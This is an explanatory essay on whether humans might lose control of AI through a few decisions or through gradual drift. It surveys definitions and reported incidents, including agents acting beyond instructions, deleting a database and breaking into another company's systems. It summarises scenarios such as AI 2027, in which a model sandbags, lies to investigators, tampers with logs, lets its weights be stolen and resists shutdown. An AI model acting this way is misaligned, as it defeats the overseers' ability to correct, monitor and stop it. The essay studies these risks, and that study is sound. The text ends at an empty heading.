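# Loss of control over AI: a few decisions or gradual drift

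## What losing control means, and three questions that get confused

Loss of control over AI is a state in which humans can no longer reliably direct, restrain or stop AI systems. The worry is nearly as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that draws on more than 100 experts. California's Senate Bill 53 now lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most capable models should identify and report, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note, writing for the research organisation Apollo Research. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

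People who take the risk seriously also disagree about how it would happen. In some accounts, a few people would face a few very large decisions and get one wrong. In others, people would gradually lose control through thousands of small choices about what to let machines do, and no one could say exactly when they lost it.

### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training means adjusting a model on vast amounts of data and feedback until it does well at a wide range of tasks, and developers cannot fully predict how the resulting model will behave. Few organisations can afford to train frontier models. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel that the United Nations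 General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel writes that, as a result, many decisions about safeguards, access and release are made inside private firms.

Much of the concern is about AI agents, which the panel defines as computer systems that can plan and act on their own towards goals, using whatever tools they have. A system that reads someone's inbox, answers what it can and books their flights is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that drafts an email for the person to check and send is not.

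Handing over the inbox is an act of delegation, which means giving an AI system authority to act or decide without a human approving each step. Delegation is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues say the danger depends partly on a system's surroundings, including how critical the processes it touches are (a power grid, say, or a shop's returns desk), what it can reach, such as the internet or cloud servers, and what it has permission to do, such as run code or move money. Any of these can increase while the model stays the same, so a company could hand over much more authority in a year in which its AI did not improve.

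Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including to build the next model. It requires no product launch, and outsiders learn about it mostly from what the developer chooses to disclose. It is already extensive. The United Nations panel cites a report that AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code.

A misaligned system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intend. This can happen by accident. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers had meant to teach it to find the coin but had taught it to go to a place, and they could not have seen this from its behaviour during training. A system with good aims can still break. Stix and colleagues call that a "pure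 malfunction" and expect it to remain possible even if somebody solves misalignment.

Takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not humans, hold decisive power over the future. It is much narrower than loss of control, because a company can lose control of a single agent for an afternoon without a takeover following. A pause is a deliberate stop to training, deployment or use. Any claim about a pause needs to include its scope and length, because the word covers both a two-week delay to one product and an open-ended halt to all of a company's training.

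### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition of their report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", so the newer wording more clearly includes cases where humans do regain control, but at extreme cost. They write that a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A footnote limits their chapter to "active" loss of control and excludes the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens without any system working against it. Their chapter on human autonomy covers some of this gradual erosion.

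The UN panel's bar is lower, at least in the version the Hindustan Times gave in November 2026, which describes loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. (The panel's July report uses the phrase without formally defining it.) This wording doesn't require recovery to be expensive, so a system that escapes its limits for an hour seems to qualify for that hour.

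The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar formula, about humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and Stix and colleagues observe that on a literal reading this happens already. One coding system wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on the web, bought an item for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest one. They doubt that the Code's drafters had such cases in mind, and their own solution is to grade events by severity:

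| Grade | What happens | Can humans contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Yes, at little or no cost |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, though perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | No |

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control falls at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to identify national-level events. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit some published definition of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. All 12 exceeded the threshold, with eight classed as Bounded and four as Strict.

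The grades are useful, but the measurement behind them is rough. Stix and colleagues wanted to plot each scenario by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), then used the same dollar estimate for both. They argue that harm that is harder to stop usually costs more, which is probably right. But an agent that quietly copied itself between servers and was impossible to remove would rank among the trivial cases if it had not yet done any damage. They exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, so the grades also leave out gradual loss of control.

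A contained incident differs from an irreversible loss of control in that human intervention still works. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an op-ed on military systems, treats this as unauthorised activity followed by containment, which seems right. Under the op-ed's definition, people must also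 be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an action within the time the situation allows, because cancelling an order can't undo an irreversible effect that has already occurred.

Another event from that summer is harder to classify because the answer depends on the definition. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July. The Hindustan Times reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it a significant loss of control. He is right for the days in question under the wording that the newspaper attributes to the UN panel, but wrong under Bengio and colleagues' definition unless the cost of recovery was far larger than anyone has suggested. Under the graded scheme, the break-in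 is probably a Deviation, because any other category would require more than a billion dollars' worth of damage.

Counts of "loss-of-control incidents" also depend on the definition. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported cases, found 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. Under the strictest definitions, the total to date is presumably zero. It is sensible to use the broad sense and always state the degree, calling it a contained loss of control when an agent escapes for an hour and an irreversible one when nobody can ever stop it.

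### Speed, number and visibility

Arguments about how people would lose control of AI often confuse three questions that have separate answers: how fast AI capability grows, whether the human choices that matter are few and large or many and small, and whether people can see at the time what they are deciding.

Of the three questions, speed has the most data. The United Nations panel reports that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take, has been doubling every four to seven months. An index by the research group Epoch AI, which pools roughly 40 tests of ability, has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. These figures measure what AI systems can do, but not who will use them, for what purposes, or in how many steps.

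The question about number is how many people decide. A discrete decision is a choice between clearly different courses that identifiable people make at a known time, such as a board's vote to release a model or hold it back. Incremental drift is a large change that comes out of many small choices, none of which was a choice of the final result. Few deciders can still make many decisions, though the two numbers are easy to confuse. A handful of firms train the frontier models, and each of them makes an enormous number of choices about what its systems may do.

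Visibility can fail in at least two ways. People may have the wrong facts. Bengio and colleagues note that leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so a good result on a safety evaluation can mislead the people who rely on it. Or people may have all the facts and still not notice that they are making an important choice, because the step in front of them looks like routine administration. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when control was lost. In that case, the point of no return, after which humans can no longer change the outcome, could pass well before any damage appeared.

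The answers to these questions can combine freely. In one invented case, a company's models improve enormously within a year, and its managers never hold a meeting about control. In March, a team lets agents merge code without review because the reviewers can't keep up. In June, the agents start scheduling training runs, and by November they are writing the safety tests for the next model. Each change saves somebody a few hours. Growth is very fast in this case, but the choices are many, small and hardly visible.

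Now suppose AI improves only a little each year for twenty years, and a cautious country requires human approval for everything its AI systems do. Then, during a war scare, nine ministers vote five to four to put the air defences under an AI system with no human veto and no quick way to switch it off. They have had two decades to study the technology, the minutes record the objections, and everyone in the room understands the decision.

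A single decision can also go unnoticed. Another fast-moving company might spend four minutes of a routine meeting deciding whether to let a new model run on its internal network. The safety report is clean, but only because the model recognised the tests and behaved safely during them.

Drift can also happen in full view. Suppose the hospitals in one system hand triage to AI, then staff rotas, then prescriptions. Every few years the system publishes the share of decisions that doctors still make, which falls from 96% to 71%, then 38%, then 9%. Each hospital would like all of them to stop, but none wants to stop alone.

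The other four combinations are also easy to imagine, but the answers may still be related in practice. Fast growth might compress many small choices into a few momentous ones, or it might do the opposite if people who have no time to deliberate start approving things without scrutiny. Judging which is more likely requires evidence about how people and organisations behave, and a forecast of how quickly the models will improve isn't enough.

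The answer matters because the precautions differ. If control depends on a few decisions, effort should go into who will make them, what evidence reaches those people, and whether they have the power to order a pause and would use it. If control erodes, the most important question may never reach even an excellent committee, so effort should go into everyday permissions, tracking how much humans still decide, and keeping the ability to work without the AI. Some writers expect a decisive moment, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, where the outcome depends on a committee's vote. Others expect erosion. One version of that view, called gradual disempowerment, is that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any coordinated seizure of power. Others hold mixed views, in which small steps build up a situation that a single choice then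 decides, and sceptics think that humans will keep control on either path.

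## The view that control turns on a few decisions

Few firms train frontier models, so only a small number of people can approve or refuse the most important steps. In each firm, a chief executive, a board and some senior staff decide whether to train a much stronger model, whether to let it work unsupervised on the company's own systems, and whether to sell it. A government could overrule them, but it would also act through a few officials. On this view, whether people keep control of AI depends on a small number of these decisions, and everything else that companies and users do with AI matters mainly because it changes the conditions in which people make those decisions.

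Concentration alone wouldn't make any choice final, since people who choose badly can usually choose again. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described something that could, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. Suppose one company's AI becomes better at AI research than the company's human staff. Each model then speeds up work on the next, and a lead of a few weeks can grow until no competitor or army could overcome it. Whatever aims the system had at that point would prevail from then on. Humans couldn't reverse the last choice they had made about it, such as whether to keep it running after a worrying test.

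One objection is that countries have held enormous leads without seizing the world. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for several years after 1945. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how a post-war plan that would have secured American dominance for a generation collapsed when Stalin saw that the West could outvote him, which led to the Cold War. Bostrom answers that many of the things that restrain human leaders would not restrain an AI. For example, people are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A system that valued its second trillion dollars as much as its first would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it if the odds were slightly better.

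Such an advantage is hard to get. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that it depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the holder might also have to be safe from future attacks. An AI that killed most people and destroyed itself in the process would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, but the mistake that let it happen would be just as permanent. The argument for irreversible mistakes therefore doesn't depend on world domination. But if destruction is enough, more systems in more hands could cause it, and more choices would matter, which weakens the view that control depends on a few decisions.

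The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On this definition the catastrophe is a single decisive event that can happen at most once, so people can't learn to prevent it by trial and error. But a single event can have many causes, and the definition covers a world that lost its potential through many careless steps as well as one that lost it through a bad vote. To show that the catastrophe depended on a few decisions, someone has to describe a moment when particular people could have chosen differently and their choice determined what followed.

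If control turns on a few decisions, people can prepare for them. They can settle in advance who votes, which test results the voters must see, and what engineers do in the first hour after a vote to stop. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported an attempt to prepare in July 2026, when the workers asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down. Preparing for thousands of small permissions is much harder. The chance to prepare makes the view attractive to people who want something to do, but it isn't evidence that the view is true.

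### The branch point in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed description of such a moment. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis as its main players, and on comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because their forecasts showed it as the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches or beats humans in every area, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

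By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain has a written list of goals and rules for its models, the "Spec", but training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check honesty only in a fairly narrow area. Agent-4 therefore ends up wanting to keep doing AI research and gain influence, and it treats the rules roughly as a profit-minded boss treats regulations. It doesn't try to escape. If it keeps looking obedient, OpenBrain will ask it to design the next model, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec.

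The company's safety researchers find three kinds of evidence against it:

- Agent-4 gets better at some safety research tasks when they add random noise to its workings. Noise should make a model worse, so this looks as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do those tasks badly on purpose.
- Probes, which are tools that read patterns inside the model, keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with either.
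- In experiments with models that the team deliberately made deceptive, the company's methods could not reliably detect or remove the deception.

None of this is proof, because the probes are known to raise false alarms and the third result shows only that the team would probably miss a scheming model if it had one. Less worried colleagues add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure servers with Agent-3, its weaker predecessor, checking its work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, which would help them design a more transparent successor. Company leaders are interested but hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. By the scenario's own figures for how much AI speeds up research, those two months equal roughly four to eight years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace.

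In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments hold summits to demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House worries about misalignment, jobs and a private company having this much power. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. It then expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees.

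The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on a system that may be working against it, and that continuing to trust Agent-4 carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away the American lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with more safety training and closer monitoring.

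In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use. OpenBrain edits the Spec and does a little retraining, which removes the warning signs but not the underlying problem, and Agent-4 becomes more careful. It builds Agent-5, which over the next two years comes to advise most senior officials, runs much of the economy and helps design a joint American and Chinese successor meant to keep the peace. In 2030 that successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

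In the other ending, the committee also votes 6–4, but public pressure and the members' own fears lead it to slow down and reassess.

### What the vote settles

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running because the faction that wants to go faster is still strong. The company's first step is to lock the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 had been using to communicate, so the copies now have to send each other messages in English that weaker models can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which gives it five times the expertise it had before.

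The researchers then take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its past research. All of them claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but when the questions get detailed, they tell contradictory lies. The team eventually learns that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of AI models and had hidden this because it planned to use the knowledge to make the next model loyal to itself. The company's leaders finally have enough evidence to shut it down.

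So the vote decides whether people will keep investigating while they still can. If the isolated copies had coordinated their lies, the same 6–4 majority might have let Agent-4 continue. Kokotajlo and his co-authors add in a footnote that the evidence that finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders would be far more than enough to persuade most people.

The best argument for treating the October vote as special is that voting to continue gradually takes away the committee's ability to choose again. If members vote to slow down, they can reverse the decision a month later, when they will know more. They could formally do the same after voting to continue, but Agent-5 soon understands which findings would make them stop and ensures that they never see any.

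Several large choices still follow the vote in the better branch. OpenBrain gives up its lead to build Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read but which speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Early in 2028 he rejects a compromise with China and tries to win outright. A bad result from any of these choices could undo the benefit of the vote, so the scenario supports the claim that control depends on a few decisions much better than the claim that it depends on one.

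### What had already happened before the vote

The scenario also contains the material for an objection to itself. Long before the committee exists, OpenBrain has handed over a great deal through choices that nobody treats as choices about control:

- In March 2027 it adopts a faster way for its models to think, called "neuralese", in which they reason in long strings of numbers instead of English. Researchers can no longer simply read what a model is thinking.
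- Over the summer it increasingly uses Agent-3 for strategy, including how to divide up resources and how to handle the government. Staff are sceptical at first and become less so as its short-term advice works out.
- By September Agent-4 exercises significant control over the company's daily operation and runs its cybersecurity. Its copies watch the network for intruders and look for security holes, which other copies repair.

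In *AI 2027*, the switch in March to neuralese, in which the AIs no longer think mostly in English, may matter more than the committee's vote in October. *AI 2027* says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still thought mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be importantly different and more optimistic. This implies that an engineering improvement is a large part of why the committee's evidence is inconclusive, and the scenario mentions no vote on that improvement.

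The AI also gains authority gradually after the vote to continue. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November after some debate. It then gives Agent-5 more autonomy in several areas at once, including power plants, new products, lobbying and military research, and leaves the old monitoring in place. When China offers major concessions for a treaty to pause, the President refuses because America is winning. In December, which AI 2027 gives as the last month when humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, Agent-5 is still gaining autonomy as officials come to rely on its advice. By mid-2028 it formally needs permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. The generals are uncomfortable about taking humans out of the loop but do it anyway, because Agent-5 has convinced them that China is building terrifying weapons.

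Someone who thinks that control turns on a few decisions can accept all of this. Drift made the decision harder, because the earlier steps left the committee with worse evidence and more to lose by stopping. But in October the humans could still choose to lock the memory and switch Agent-4 off, and in the slowdown ending they do. This is a reasonable reply, but it relies on the shutdown working, and AI 2027 expresses doubts about that.

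### What the authors think of their own fork

Kokotajlo and his colleagues first wrote the version in which OpenBrain races ahead, because it seemed most plausible to them. They had not set out to write a story about a vote, but they added a second ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point. For that ending, they chose the path from there that they thought most likely to keep humans in control. They say they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, though they think slowing down is better than racing. Their own policy proposal is to delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026. They explored many other branches and invite readers to branch the story wherever they think it first goes wrong.

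This limits what the two 6–4 votes can prove. The matching numbers make it look as if one member's change of mind would decide humanity's fate, but the writers chose both the numbers and October as the point where the story divides. Real committees may not decide by weighing two cases and counting hands. Exercises and expert comments can show that a close vote is plausible, but not that the future would depend on it.

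Readers have also asked why a system as capable as Agent-4 would let the committee rule against it. It could have leaked embarrassing facts about the members who favoured caution, or tilted its advice towards the other faction. One author replied that he had considered this and decided not to change the story. He suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics. The committee might also have decided, out of Agent-4's sight, to lock the memory, and acted before it could respond. If Agent-4 could persuade the committee, the result would be the race ending, so the objection makes the slowdown ending less likely but not the scenario as a whole.

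The second reply is weak, because locking the memory would take planning, coding and testing, and people would have to do that work on a network Agent-4 was in charge of. The third is a sound defence of the scenario, but if Agent-4 can sway the vote, the humans on the committee aren't really deciding anything in October, and the choice that mattered was whichever earlier one let Agent-4 influence them. The author called the objection the best the team had received so far. He added that nobody in their wargames had tried these tactics, though he said the players may have lacked imagination.

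### Several companies instead of one

*AI 2027* has a single dominant American company, OpenBrain, which makes a single committee look more important than it might really be. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each about a month behind. The other big change is that Agent-4 resists. In a comment on the new scenario, Kokotajlo admits that the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to switch it off.

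This time Agent-4 expects that its makers may catch it, so early in October it uses its control over much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal a complete copy of it, and it hides the traces. It then allies with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned. On 10 October the memo leaks, as before, and OpenBrain locks the shared memory.

The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to test each other under government supervision, instead of leaving the matter to a company committee. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against humans, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House decides that it can't let a system keep running if it is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy.

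He makes roughly the choice that the safety team had begged for in *AI 2027*, on imperfect evidence and against strong pressure to race, but it comes too late to settle anything. China also freezes its copies, but Agent-4 has already sent itself to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers around the world. In November it posts itself publicly and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, offering them a way to stand up to the United States. More than a dozen countries start using it.

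Other big choices follow. An Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in December, and the United States retaliates only against the drone infrastructure. This avoids a world war, which would have been the misaligned AIs' best chance of takeover. Washington then accepts a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing for a time, along with a secret bargain that gives three quarters of space to the two misaligned AIs. Humanity survives and spreads to other planets, but it has permanently lost most of what it might have had.

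In this version, identifiable people still make major decisions, in the White House, in Beijing and in each country that has to decide whether to host Agent-4. But no single group could have determined the outcome with the right vote. The theft did the most to defeat the shutdown order, and nobody at OpenBrain knew it had happened.

It's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from having several companies, because the new scenario also assumes that aligning AI is somewhat easier, that the American government is more competent, and that AIs are better at manipulating people. Agent-4 could have let thieves in even if its company had no American rivals, so the shutdown probably fails because of Agent-4's resistance. The extra companies mostly seem to help. They rush products to market, and as a result a hospital system's faulty software update kills four patients in the spring. The deaths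 make the public and the government take the leaked memo more seriously. The extra companies also give Washington a trustworthy model to fall back on. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of upheavals and the grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in the team's exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war.

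## The view that control erodes through many small choices

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves in small steps and each system does roughly what its owner asked. The paper draws on older warnings, including AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay about a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, by contrast, people lose control because an AI system seeks power and hides this from the humans who could stop it.

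### Why institutions serve people at all

Economies and governments mostly produce things that people want, though far from perfectly. People cause some of this deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on human labour and thought may matter more, though it is less visible.

Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. A customer can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend mostly because she does useful work herself. Consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP, and by their figures the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed around 60% for over a century. So humans supply most of the work and most of the demand, and companies that ignore what humans want don't last long.

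Governments need people too. A state that depends on taxes has a reason to educate its taxpayers, and a state that needs a motivated army has a reason to give soldiers' families some rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and police sometimes refuse. Culture has a similar but weaker protection. A harmful ideology can spread for a long time, but it loses believers if it ruins the communities that hold it.

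Depending on people did not make institutions good. Kulveit and colleagues mention human trafficking and genocide, and claim only that this dependence limited how badly things could go and for how long.

It is hard to know how much the dependence of economies and states on people keeps them serving human interests, because no modern economy or state has existed without it. The closest evidence offered for this view is the rentier state, a government that lives on something like oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes and tends to become less answerable to them. This is suggestive, but rentier states still need human soldiers and clerks, so they only show what happens when one kind of dependence weakens. Their outcomes also vary. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that institutions built in a period of dependence can survive the loss of some of it.

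### Why competition punishes restraint

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually take over both the arithmetic and the judgement about when to use it, which would leave people without more complex work to move into.

Companies can erode human control over AI without anyone wanting to. Suppose two freight companies buy the same AI system for setting prices, and one requires a manager to approve every quote. If the managers improve few quotes and delay all of them, that company loses customers and eventually drops the rule or goes bankrupt. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same competitive pressure on decisions about investment, suppliers and hiring.

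Other pressures also favor replacing human workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, while training a human expert takes years. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AI systems. People may stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, and employers may stop paying for the training, leaving fewer competent people to hire by the time anyone considers going back to human staff.

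The early stages might feel like progress. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, humans will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. At that stage, someone who loses a contract would lose it to another person with better tools. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, we could infer very little about what comes next from several years of rising pay.

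The pressure to hand control to AI is especially strong in the military, because a general who keeps humans in charge of slower weapons may be accused of losing the war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how failing to adopt superior AI can look irresponsible for national security, even though each adoption makes operations harder for humans to follow. The paper also says that human control helped avoid nuclear war, which sometimes required disobedience, and asks whether military AI systems could allow it.

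People inside the industry make similar predictions. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a Harvard lecture, an OpenAI employee speaking personally imagines a company whose AI does its research, negotiates its contracts and makes its products better than any human competitor could. If people only slow the business down, its managers and owners have a powerful incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". The title refers to the expectation, common in the industry but rarely stated, that human primacy will end. The lecture leaves open whether humans would do well afterwards. It suggests that some of the people building these systems find Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning convincing, but it isn't independent evidence that this will happen, since its own reasoning is almost the same.

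The argument is weakest in assuming that human oversight costs more than it saves. If a manager's approval catches one ruinous order in ten thousand, it may save more than it costs, and customers, insurers or courts may demand it even if it doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues say that companies with strict oversight would "likely" fall behind. They don't measure how capable AI has to be before that happens, and that threshold probably differs a lot between advertising and surgery.

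### One chain through the economy, the state and culture

The country in the following example is invented, but the links come from Kulveit and colleagues.

In one scenario, banks, insurers and retailers replace most of their office staff with AI agents over a few years. Profits rise and wages fall as a share of national income. People who have lost their pay can buy much less, so companies have less reason to make what they want. Parliament responds sensibly by taxing AI profits and paying every adult an income, and a large majority of voters supports the law.

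The law deals with poverty, but it changes who depends on whom. The government used to rely on its citizens' work for revenue. Now it relies on the AI companies, while the citizens rely on the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the job of making the economy serve people has moved to the state just as the state has less reason to do it. Meanwhile, the government has automated much of its administration and policing because the AI is fast and doesn't take bribes. Strikes by clerks no longer stop government work, and few officers are left who could refuse an order to break up a protest, so the government risks much less by ignoring voters.

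The AI companies spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Many people now get their news, tutoring and companionship from AI. When an opposition party proposes a limit on automation, it has to persuade voters who learn about it from AI systems, depend on AI profits for their income, and may be fond of an AI friend. The proposal fails, more companies automate, and the next proposal comes from people with even less influence.

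This chain includes a big decision, made by vote on a particular date, but the voters were deciding how to share money. The state stopped needing them as a side effect of that law and of many purchases by companies and police departments.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. They also say that the links between these systems are neutral, in that money can buy bad laws as easily as good ones. That is true, but it means the links can also help people keep their influence. Voters who still had power could use the state to protect their wages, and their wages would help them keep their power. The losses reinforce one another only if something pushes all three systems in the same direction, and in the paper's account that push is mostly competition. So the claim that losses reinforce one another largely depends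 on the claim that those who hold back lose to competitors who don't.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this gradual loss of control could end. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services, but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

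People could also keep all their formal powers and still lose control. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, describes the subtlest way in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* He calls it agenda control. The AI has no vote but shapes which options people see. A minister might choose among three plans without learning about a fourth that the system left out. Boudreaux thinks this might feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to be getting easier.

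### Small harms that end in collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also thinks that many small steps could lead to an existential catastrophe, but she expects the steps to do visible harm and end in a crash. She calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis, which matches Ord's definition of catastrophe as a single decisive event. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

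Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that can attack power grids. Surveillance has spread in democracies and dictatorships, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and the economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. She calls the scenario MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

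Then a cyberattack that uses AI hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Nobody believes official announcements, so governments can't restore order, and they are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The attack does so much damage because earlier harms have already weakened society. The same blackout in a society with solvent banks, trusted news and governments on speaking terms would cause a terrible few weeks and then end. Kasirzadeh takes this reasoning from systems analysis, the study of how parts of a connected whole affect one another. When one power station fails, for example, others carry its load, and they fail too if they were already near their limits. Each small harm in her scenario uses up some spare capacity, and past a certain threshold even a modest shock can bring down the rest.

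The two hypotheses therefore differ more in their causes than in how quickly the end comes. In the decisive case the cause is a single AI system that can reach almost everything, while in the accumulative case many systems each damage particular areas and the damage adds up. Either could end in one disastrous week. An investigator who looked only at that week would probably blame the hackers, although they could not have done so much harm without the damage of the previous twenty years.

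Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that is harder to notice, because it needs no trigger and many of its steps are improvements that people asked for. Kasirzadeh describes a society that is getting weaker, so on her account we should expect more blackouts, frauds, crashes and riots along the way. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, GDP could grow quickly and crime could fall even while people were losing the most control. A decade of calm would therefore be evidence against Kasirzadeh's account but hardly any evidence against relative disempowerment. That makes Kulveit and colleagues' account harder to refute, which is a weakness in a theory even if it is true.

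Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. Her account requires that shocks spread and that the damage is permanent. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most of the economies and supply chains it disrupted recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

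### Would people put up with it?

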